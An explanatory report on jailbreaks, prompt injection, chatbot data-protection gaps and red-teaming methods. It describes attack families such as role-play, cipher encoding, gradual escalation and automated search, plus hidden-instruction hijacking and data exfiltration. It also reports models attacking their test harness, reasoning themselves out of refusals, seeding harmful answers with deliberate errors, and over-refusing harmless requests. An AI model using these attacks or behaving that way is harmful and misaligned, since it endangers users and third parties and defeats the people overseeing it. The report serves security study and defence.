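# Jailbreaks and data-protection gaps in deployed general-purpose chatbots

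## What a deployed chatbot consists of and how it can fail

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, on almost any subject. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each runs on a large language model. Its maker first trains the model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text, then trains it further to be useful and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malicious software or biological weapons.

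A deployed chatbot is a model together with its instructions, filters, application, stored data and connected tools, and a failure can start in any of them. Chatbots have two weaknesses that matter to users and buyers. Users can prompt a chatbot to give help that its maker forbids, a practice known as jailbreaking. Chatbots also take in a great deal of private material, and some of it reaches people who have no right to it or is used for purposes the user never had in mind.

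### The path of one message

Suppose an employee uploads a supplier's contract and asks a chatbot to summarise it and email the summary to a colleague. The application (a website, a phone app, an add-in for a word processor) combines her message, the file and any earlier turns of the conversation into one long text. That text begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model before the user's first message. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as a helpful financial assistant. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps open every conversation with a system prompt that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. For its current models, the company publishes one version, which it uses in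 some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions it uses in other chats.

An input filter then checks the text. This is usually a classifier, a separate, smaller model used only to recognise forbidden material. Besides what the user types, the filters on Anthropic's Fable models review memory, web search results, files and content from connected services, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If the employee's supplier were a toxicology laboratory, the contract alone could in principle trigger a block. In the Claude apps, most blocked requests go to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

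The model receives any input that passes the filters. Its own safeguard is its training, which makes it inclined to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these trained refusals as one layer of protection, alongside classifiers around the model and detection of abuse after the fact. The model and the filters are not fully separate, since some of OpenAI's classifiers use the model's internal activations.

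To send an email, the model writes a request to use a tool. The application carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. A chatbot that works this way with little supervision is called an agent. The application can also supply text from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, it searches a collection of files and adds the relevant passages to the model's input.

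An output filter checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that a refusal can arrive halfway through a response and advises discarding the partial text. The application then displays the text that passes the filter. This step can be risky because some applications insert the model's output into a web page, or build a command from it and run the command without a person checking it.

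Finally, the system stores the conversation so that the user can return to it and the provider can look for abuse. NIST lists logging user activity among the defences against attacks, but the logs also increase the data-protection risk because they are another store of private text that could be leaked.

### Who controls the parts

Who controls these parts depends on how a person or company obtains the chatbot. The usual division is as follows, though contracts and settings vary.

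| Part | Consumer app | Business subscription | Programming access (API) | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application and display | Provider | Provider; customer's administrators choose some settings | Developer | Operator |
| System prompt | Provider | Provider, sometimes with the customer's additions | Developer | Operator |
| Filters | Provider | Provider | Provider; developer can add more | Operator, if there are any |
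| Model | Provider | Provider | Provider | Operator, who can alter it |
| Tools and documents | Provider offers, user connects | Provider offers, administrators permit | Developer | Operator |
| Storage | Provider; user has some choices | Provider, on terms agreed with the customer | Provider and developer, each for its own copy | Operator |

The API column most often surprises companies. Developers who build on Claude through the API do not get the Claude apps' system prompt, and Anthropic notes that its updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. The provider's classifiers still run, but developers have to set up what happens after a block. According to Anthropic, the API returns a refusal as an ordinary successful response with a reason code, and switches to another model only if the developer has set that up. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT,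 the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but OpenAI writes that on the API the task stops.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. An operator that does so controls the data, because conversations can stay on its own machines, but it also takes on every other duty. The download does not include the maker's filters, and an operator that can change the parameters can also train away the model's refusals, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention.

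### Three kinds of failure

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user is the attacker, and any harm falls on other people, such as the victims of malware the user writes with that help, and on the reputation of the chatbot's maker.

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the chatbot will read, such as an email or a web page, and the chatbot follows them. The victim is usually the chatbot's user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model does.

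The attack works because the model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the CV as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next. SQL injection was a comparable flaw in older software, where text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed it by writing queries in a way that stops the database from treating the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, and that prompt injection may therefore never go away entirely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its authority. He recommends limiting what the model can do and not using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

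Security writers use these terms differently. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, reproduced in the maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, are based on how the software works. Prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison also objected when an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy classed jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection. The 2025 edition treats a jailbreak as one type of "direct prompting attack", which the main user carries out, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by third parties. Classifying attacks by attacker is more useful to a company weighing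 its risks, because it shows whether the company must guard against its own users or against anyone who can get a document in front of the chatbot. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind.

In a data-protection gap, the provider or the application exposes, keeps or reuses what people have entered, without anyone tricking the chatbot. The cause is a careless default, a software fault or a policy the user never read. NIST classifies attacks, so its privacy category covers attackers seeking information they should not have and leaves out providers that keep chats for years or train new models on them. Security checklists have a similar slant. OWASP (2026), a community security project, puts prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second in its list of the ten main risks in language-model applications, as SC Media reports. The list is a guide to securing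 applications, so a company that worked through all ten entries would still need to ask what its provider routinely does with the data.

### Three cases that test the lines

When a user coaxes a chatbot into printing its system prompt, the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, and the methods overlap. NIST cites research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. But the user gets no dangerous help, and the leak often does little harm. Anthropic, for example, publishes one version of its own prompt online. SecureFlag, a security training company, advises developers in its page on the OWASP list to assume that users can discover hidden text and never to put passwords or other credentials in it. If the prompt does contain credentials, extracting it exposes an existing data-protection gap. The same is true of customer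 records that a developer gives the model in the hope that it will only summarise them. The classification therefore depends more on what the hidden text contains than on how the user extracted it.

When a hidden instruction in a document makes an assistant send one of the user's files to a stranger, the attack is a prompt injection that results in exfiltration, the movement of data to someone with no right to it. The user did nothing wrong, and the model may not have broken any rule about forbidden topics, since emailing a file is an ordinary action. A filter tuned to weapons and malware is therefore unlikely to block it. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, describes its tests of such attacks. In a simulated office, staff planted instructions telling an agent to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown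 recipient, run hostile code, or send deceptive emails. The agent, which ran on a Claude model from October 2024, frequently complied across the three kinds of task.

That model is now old, and newer ones resist better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessor to jailbreaks and, separately, to prompt injections. However, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. With that many attempts, one success shows only that a model was not immune, and the models differed sharply in how often they failed.

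In the same case, whoever built the application also chose to let the assistant read a stranger's document, open private files and send mail without asking. Together, these permissions are enough to leak data. David C relays the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under that rule, the hidden instruction may still influence the model, but the model can't leak the file.

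In the remaining case, a user creates a link to a conversation so that a colleague can read it, and some weeks later the conversation appears in a search engine. The application made a public page and the search engine indexed it. There was no attack, and the model was not involved. It is fair to object that the user chose to share the conversation if the application made clear that anyone on the web could find the page, but the objection is weak if the user reasonably thought the link was only for the colleague. Either way, the remedy is to change the sharing feature and its wording, since safety training would not have prevented the exposure.

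### Testing the model and testing the product

Much jailbreak research tests attacks on a model with no filters around it. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the effect of those filters. They write the full product as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the attacker's prompt, and count an attack as successful only if it gets past both the input and output filters and still yields a harmful answer. They assembled 417 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and examined ten known attacks, seven models and several filters.

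Jailbreaks can succeed far less often against a chatbot with filters than against the model alone. One attack, which adapts to the model's defences, succeeded 99% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, when it had no filters. Five of the six filters tested, including OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard, each caught every attempt at one stage or the other. Across the study, at least one filter could detect nearly every attack, and Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

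That conclusion needs care because a deployed product has only the filters it runs, which may not be the best ones tested. When an attack on Llama 3.1 disguised requests as programming tasks, OpenAI's moderation service missed 76% of cases, while Meta's Llama Guard missed 20% and its Prompt Guard missed none. A filter that catches every attack may also block many harmless requests, so the study included harmless counterparts. The models in the study are small or dated by the standards of late 2026. NIST points out that attackers can also target the filters, and that a filter may share weaknesses with the model it guards.

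The same caution applies to developers' own figures. OpenAI tested whether its models, when given very hard hacking exercises, would attack the surrounding test system instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI adds that these runs had no cyber safeguards and do not describe normal production use. The 56% figure is informative about the model's tendencies but does not measure how often ChatGPT misbehaves.

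A test of the finished product has the opposite limitation, because it measures the behaviour of one configuration on one day. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter on its Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own testing, the change cut the number of biology requests that the system handed to a weaker model by about 85%. Measurements of over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, taken in July would have been badly outdated by mid-August, though the product's name had not changed. The new filter also reached Anthropic's own apps before it reached Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so for a time the same question could be treated differently depending on where a customer had bought access.

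Testers can be wrong about which model they are testing. Once a Claude conversation has switched from Fable to the weaker Opus, it stays there unless the user switches back, so a long attack aimed at Fable may spend most of its turns on Opus. The app labels each switch, so a careful tester will notice. Some safeguards have been harder to see. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to make Fable 5's restrictions on AI-development work visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". OpenAI's Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. A professional attacker's account might well get that rating, and the test results would then understate what an ordinary account can obtain.

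A clean test result for the product also does not show that the model underneath is safe. If a filter blocked the harmful answers, the model may still produce them when someone gets around the filter or, with an open-weight model, runs it without one. A company choosing a chatbot therefore needs results for the configuration it will run, with its own system prompt, tools and access route. Those results cover only what the chatbot writes and does. Attack prompts will not reveal how long the provider keeps a conversation, who can read it or whether it is used for training. The company can check these by reading the contract, reviewing the settings and inspecting the application.

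## Jailbreaks and why safety training does not stop them all

A chatbot learns to refuse requests in the training that follows its first stage, in which it learns to predict text. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The developer trains the model on example answers written by people. People then compare the model's own answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Because these raters look for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the same process trains the model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

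Safety training lowers the probability that a model will give a harmful answer but does not remove the ability to write one that it learned earlier, as Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. A jailbreak raises that probability again.

Chatbot makers have changed what they reward in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI used to train its models to judge a request and then either comply fully or refuse. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with two questions about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both asked for the same information, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model refused that one and answered the other with detailed figures.

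For GPT-5, OpenAI graded the answer instead. The model's reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a severely unsafe answer received no reward however helpful it was. The model could still get a good reward by declining and offering a safe alternative. OpenAI compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The newer method was safer on requests that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, and about as safe as the older one on openly malicious requests. This should make it harder to get dangerous details just by sounding innocent, but the safeguard is still a trained tendency that attackers can work against in other ways.

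### Two causes, proposed in 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation of why jailbreaks succeed. It proposes two causes and tests the explanation with attacks built from each.

Wei and colleagues called the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts the first two aims in conflict with the third. One attack told the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Training rewards the model for following that harmless-looking instruction, and in ordinary writing an agreeable opening seldom leads into a refusal, so the model goes on to answer the request. The attack worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4. When they replaced the agreeable phrase with a neutral greeting, it worked on 6%, which suggests that the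 phrase itself mattered.

The second cause, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model learns unusual languages, formats and codes in its first stage of training, but its maker may never have trained it to refuse requests written in them. Wei and colleagues disguised requests in a standard computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, but GPT-4, the more capable model, could read them and gave the forbidden answer to 34% of them.

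For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded against GPT-4, and at least one succeeded against Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests that both models refused when asked plainly, three of the attacks together got GPT-4 to answer 96% and Claude to answer 99%. Claude v1.3 had apparently been specially trained against harmful role-play, and it refused every role-play attack, as well as a harmless question put in the same form. Other attacks still worked, so training against one method had done little to stop the others.

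Those models are long obsolete, and Wei and colleagues could not look inside them. They acknowledged that their evidence for the two causes was indirect.

### What later research confirmed and changed

Researchers have since found a likely mechanism for the first cause, competing objectives. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. If anything gets the model past a refusal at that point, the rest of the answer follows much as it would have without safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as a known property of current models. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes experiments that disabled individual attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of a text. Some heads promoted refusing and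 others promoted continuing, a division inside the model that resembles competing objectives.

The evidence fits the second cause, gaps in the coverage of safety training, less neatly. In some cases models answer harmful requests even though they can tell that the requests are harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes signals inside models that mark a harmful answer more clearly as it gets longer, while the model continues to write it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examined models that had received extra training in reasoning on harmless material such as mathematics and code. The original models had answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The retrained ones answered between 60% and 95%, although they could still classify the requests as harmful. In a substantial share of the cases where they answered, the model had argued itself out of refusing in its written reasoning, with no attacker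 involved. Safety training may therefore fail to make models refuse requests they recognise as harmful, as well as fail to make them recognise harm.

Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness. In these cases, safety training covered the kind of request but included too few examples, so small changes in wording can get the model to answer. They also write that researchers still do not understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks. Papers also classify some attacks differently. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) puts attacks found by automated search under competing objectives, while Peláez-González and colleagues put them under lack of robustness. The original two causes remain in use, for example in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). They are a good guide to the weaknesses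 that attacks exploit, but they explain less about what happens inside the model during a successful attack.

Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, and so far that looks right. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies described a public contest in which more capable models resisted attack only a little better. The large gains he had seen came from companies investing in defences, including filters around the model.

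### How the main families of attack work

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, sorts single-message jailbreaks into 17 mechanisms (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Most attacks fall into one or more of four broader families.

**Assumed roles and false authority.** The attacker gives the model a part to play, or claims a profession or purpose that would make the request legitimate. This exploits competing objectives, since staying in character or serving the supposed expert is a way of being helpful. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) hypothesizes that fictional framing succeeds because the model starts to prioritize completing the story over safety. The method is old, but role-play and template attacks were still among the most successful in the MLCommons tests of eight open-weight models.

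A maker can train a model against the characters and stories it has already seen, but an attacker can always write new ones. Training it to refuse all role-play and fiction would also hinder novelists, teachers and real security staff, who use them for ordinary work. Claude v1.3's refusal of a harmless role-play question is an example of a maker going too far.

**Disguised wording and encoding.** The attacker translates the request, replaces the sensitive words, breaks it into fragments or puts it into a cipher. This is the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. The number of possible disguises is practically unlimited, and more of them become usable as models improve. In 2023 Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in one simple letter-substitution cipher and warned that its successors might. By 2026 researchers at Anthropic had found that Claude Opus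 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. When a model becomes able to read a new cipher, its safety training may not cover it. A filter that runs on a weaker model may be unable to read the cipher at all, which is why Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

In **gradual escalation**, the attacker starts with an innocent subject and moves towards the forbidden one over several turns. Shida and colleagues cite a 2024 attack of this type that succeeded more than 70% of the time, and point out that each message looks harmless on its own. Kai Shu, a computer scientist at Emory University, says in *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, published in Communications of the ACM, that language models are particularly susceptible to this gradual manipulation.

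Both of the 2023 causes seem to apply. A model's tendency to stay consistent with the earlier conversation competes with refusing, and safety training that focuses on single requests would cover long conversations poorly. Wei and colleagues did not test the method and listed it as an open question. The method has no single bad message that a maker could add to a list of blocked examples. A defence has to judge where the whole conversation is heading, but many legitimate conversations also move from general to specific questions.

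**Automated search.** A program tries many variations of a prompt and keeps those that bring the model closer to answering or the filter closer to letting the text through. The result can be a string of characters that no person would think to write. Researchers disagree about the cause, as the conflicting classifications above show, but lack of robustness seems the better explanation when the change to the text carries no meaning. According to Shida and colleagues, makers have become better at resisting the early published strings. However, blocking a string does not stop someone from running the search again, and one run can yield many results. In the Anthropic study described below, a single run produced 135 usable openings for a prompt.

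Jailbreak techniques can work better in combination. The most successful individual prompts that Wei and colleagues tested combined techniques, and Shida and colleagues reported the same pattern three years later on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. One technique alone succeeded in 14.3% of cases and a combination of three in 71.4%. These figures deserve some caution because they represent one and five of only seven categories of harm, a combination of just two of the techniques did equally well, and the researchers work for a security company. Combinations are still a practical problem, because their number grows far too quickly for a maker to include them all in training.

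### Universal and one-off jailbreaks

A one-off jailbreak gets one forbidden answer, but it may depend on the exact wording of that request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. Davies describes it as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. His team concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a harmful project usually takes many exchanges with the model. Someone trying to develop a weapon, for example, would have follow-up questions and would gain little from a jailbreak that had to be reinvented for each one.

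In 2024 Microsoft publicised Skeleton Key, an early jailbreak claimed to work this broadly. Russinovich (2024), in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, wrote that it could override the purpose of the system message and produce any content.

The distinction explains much of the conflicting news about jailbreaks. A maker can truthfully report that its new model is very hard to break while users post offensive answers from it within days. Davies measured difficulty by how long his team needed, which he admitted was rough. On one model, getting past the maker's special protections against biological misuse took around five hours, while attacks on other harmful subjects took about ten minutes. He also compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the earlier one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while the later one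 took more than seven hours. At the time of the talk, his team had broken every model it had tested.

### What a model can still do after a jailbreak

A common reply is that jailbroken answers are not much use, because the model also has to decode a cipher, keep up a character or work around strange instructions, which makes its answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found evidence of this loss, which it named the jailbreak tax and measured as the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears under the jailbreak. For some attacks, the loss exceeded 90%.

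In May 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether this still held for its stronger models. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Experienced red-teamers, people who attack systems to find weaknesses, had developed most of them against safeguards in actual use. Some of these red-teamers had submitted their jailbreaks to Anthropic for a reward, and others worked for expert organisations. The remaining jailbreaks came from published research.

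The team applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks, and ran them on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. A determined attacker would look for the best way to ask, so they tried ten styles of questioning for each jailbreak and kept the best score. They then calculated

loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

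With the jailbreaks applied, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. Most of the Opus loss came from one benchmark, on planning gene-cloning experiments, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four, it lost between nothing and about 6%. Jailbroken Opus still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without jailbreaks on all five benchmarks. Much of the difference between models arose because the weaker ones often failed to decode the cipher and never got to the question. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more, and accuracy fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed recall.

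These results are evidence against the claim that jailbroken answers are useless, at least for the strongest models. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, and most of the 28 methods would not work against Claude today because Anthropic's current filters stop them. Some of the complicated ciphers got past the filters fairly often but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

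The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that Zhu and colleagues ran against Anthropic's own filters. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded the filter between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. Prompts that evaded the filter more successfully did not reduce accuracy more, so defenders cannot count on a stronger attack producing a worse answer. The paper recommends, against Anthropic's interest, that makers stop relying on the ability a model loses when jailbroken to argue that it is safe to release.

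The result may not hold for longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals used tools to work through 30 biology research tasks, and nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by 40% on average. The test was rough because the model often dropped the cipher partway through, and a skilled attacker might adapt the methods better.

The other reason is that the questions were harmless. Some models respond to harmful requests with answers that look dangerous but contain deliberate mistakes. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) used 154 such answers in its tests. A model has no reason to do this on a harmless exam question, so Zhu and colleagues could not have detected it. Their study shows that jailbreaks leave most of the ability of the best models intact, but not whether the models use that ability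 on harmful requests.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Most jailbreaks are easy to recognise, but researchers disagree about four kinds of case. The number of successes counted in a test therefore depends on how researchers define a jailbreak.

A jailbroken chatbot may stop refusing but give instructions that would not work. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not, because they were studying how attackers get past refusals. Wu and colleagues used a stricter standard, which required the answer to be relevant and correct, with its steps in a workable order and enough detail to use. They applied it to samples of answers that four public benchmarks had recorded as successful jailbreaks. Between 22% and 51% of the answers failed on three of the benchmarks, and none failed on the fourth. The samples were small, with 49 to 77 answers each, and nobody independently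 settled the disagreements between the stricter standard and the benchmarks.

Defining a jailbreak requires specifying whether the safeguard is meant to stop the model from answering or to stop the user from gaining an ability. The second purpose makes more sense for malware, since a program that does not run is little help to a criminal. Wu and colleagues accept that any response other than a refusal is a failure when the request is for sexual images of children or routes to chemical and biological weapons. For hateful or sexual material, there may be no correct answer to check.

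**The answer is widely available.** Throughout their paper, Wei and colleagues used the example of asking which tools would cut down a road sign. GPT-4 refused the question but answered it under a jailbreak, although the information is easy to find in a hardware shop. To settle such cases, a definition must state how much help counts, and compared with what. MLCommons rates the help an answer gives from 0 to 2. General or widely available information gets 1, and only specific, usable help that materially increases the user's ability to do harm gets 2. OpenAI's newer policy has a similar threshold and permits a broad overview of how car thieves work, so a user who obtains one has not jailbroken anything. If the maker's rules forbid the answer, it seems better to record a jailbreak with little harm than to deny that the safeguard failed.

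*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, describes a jailbreak as starting from a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse, which the attacker then transforms. Testers can check whether the model refuses by sending the plain request first. Maple and colleagues did this with 264 requests. The eight models they tested gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain versions and 18.65% of the versions altered by known attacks. Without testing the plain versions, they would have attributed the entire 18.65% to the attacks. A model that answers a plain harmful request has a gap in its safeguards that its maker may need to fix, but it has not been jailbroken.

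The fireworks questions are a harder version of this. A tester who is refused and then switches to the milder wording has carried out a jailbreak, but a hobbyist who happens to use the same words has not, although he receives the same answer. A definition that covers both cases needs to mention the attempt to get round the safeguard as well as the text of the prompt.

One deployer may allow an answer that another forbids. A security firm might set up a chatbot to explain how a piece of malware works, while a shop using the same model tells its chatbot to discuss only orders and returns. Published tests show that the verdict on an answer depends on the policy used to judge it. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined answers from existing benchmarks under a different policy, and some of the labels flipped. One benchmark required an unambiguous example of the harmful behaviour, whereas the new policy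 also counted practical help that came with a disclaimer as a violation.

A definition of a jailbreak must therefore specify whose rules apply, the model maker's or the deployer's, and to which product. The security firm's customers are using its chatbot as intended. A shopper who gets the same explanation from the shop's chatbot has broken the shop's restriction. If the model's maker permits such explanations, the fault lies with the shop's set-up, not the maker's safety training. If the firm's chatbot serves only its own analysts and an outsider gets in by posing as one, that is a jailbreak, because the firm never gave the outsider permission.

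## How chatbots are red-teamed

Red-teamers attack a chatbot to find its weaknesses, either with permission or in the public interest. Most follow roughly the same order: they choose the outcomes the chatbot must not produce, decide what attackers can see and what resources they can use, attack, judge the responses, report what worked to the maker, and test again after the fix.

### The stages of a test

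The first stage turns a policy into something a tester can check. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a rule against using a model for malicious cyberattacks. It advises developers to restate the rule as a requirement that safeguards prevent such use, and to specify which attackers they have in mind. A safeguard that stops a curious teenager may not stop a professional, so a test result means little unless the attacker is specified.

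Testers next decide how much access the attacker will have. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels in *The Attacker Moves Second*. An attacker with full access can look inside the model and calculate how a change to the prompt would affect the answer. An attacker with partial access can see the scores the model gives to possible next words. An attacker with the least access sees only the answer, as an ordinary user does.

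The result also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. When CAISI made one attempt at each of five hijacking tasks against an agent, the average success rate was 57%. With 25 attempts at each task, it rose to 80%.

Testers disagree about how many resources to allow an attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, and they would not call a defence secure if an attacker could defeat it with a day on a cluster of ordinary processors. The AI Security Institute has proposed measuring how much effort an attacker needs, then estimating how many real attackers that would deter. Because testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, it suggests testing them separately and combining the results. For a company choosing a chatbot, an estimate of effort is probably more useful than a test of whether the defences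 can be beaten at all, since no leading model has withstood the institute's testers.

Attacks work best when testers adapt them to the target. In CAISI's tests, the strongest ready-made attack hijacked an agent running on an October 2024 Claude model 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the British institute then developed attacks for that model on one set of tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back.

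Someone then has to decide which responses count as successful attacks. In automated tests, the judge is often another language model, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

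How quickly a maker can fix a reported weakness depends on its cause. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, and its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

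Fixing a gap in a filter can take time and cause more harmless requests to be blocked. In June 2026 Amazon researchers bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company spent part of the next two weeks training a new classifier, which blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases. An attacker who adapted the technique might succeed more often. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than the earlier safeguards did.

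### Fixed prompts and human experts

The cheapest method is to send every model the same list of known attacks. Anyone can repeat the test, the results are easy to compare, and it can reveal old weaknesses that have returned. But it can't reveal a weakness that nobody has thought of, and developers may have trained their models on the same prompts.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed how misleading tests based on lists of old prompts can be. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences were meant to keep a model focused on its user's request, by marking the trusted text or by repeating the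 request after the untrusted material. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team tested each defence in isolation, so the figures do not carry over to a commercial chatbot with several layers of protection, but they are a good reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate measured only with old prompts.

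Human experts can change their approach when an attack fails and can find weaknesses that no prepared list covers. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Human testing is expensive, though, and its results are hard to reproduce because some testers are much better than others.

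Experts also use software. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report, describes how four members of the AI Security Institute asked a chatbot about anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them detailed instructions. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. The same red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

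### Automated attackers

An automated attacker runs in a loop. One model receives a forbidden goal and writes a prompt to achieve it, the target chatbot answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacking model uses the answer and the score to revise its prompt, and the loop repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a set limit. An automated attacker can work through thousands of goals, and it adapts to the target as a person would.

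OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically for red-teaming, and it mainly looks for prompt injections (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). GPT-Red writes an attack to a file, and a tool places the text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in one search result. The tool then runs the target and returns a record of what the target did, along with feedback from judges. In an experiment with a different attacking model, Wallace and colleagues found that refining one attack in this way worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

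During training, GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the models defending against it earned one when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. Each side faced a harder opponent as the other improved. Automatic checks rejected attacks that a real outsider could not have made, and GPT-Red earned no reward for them.

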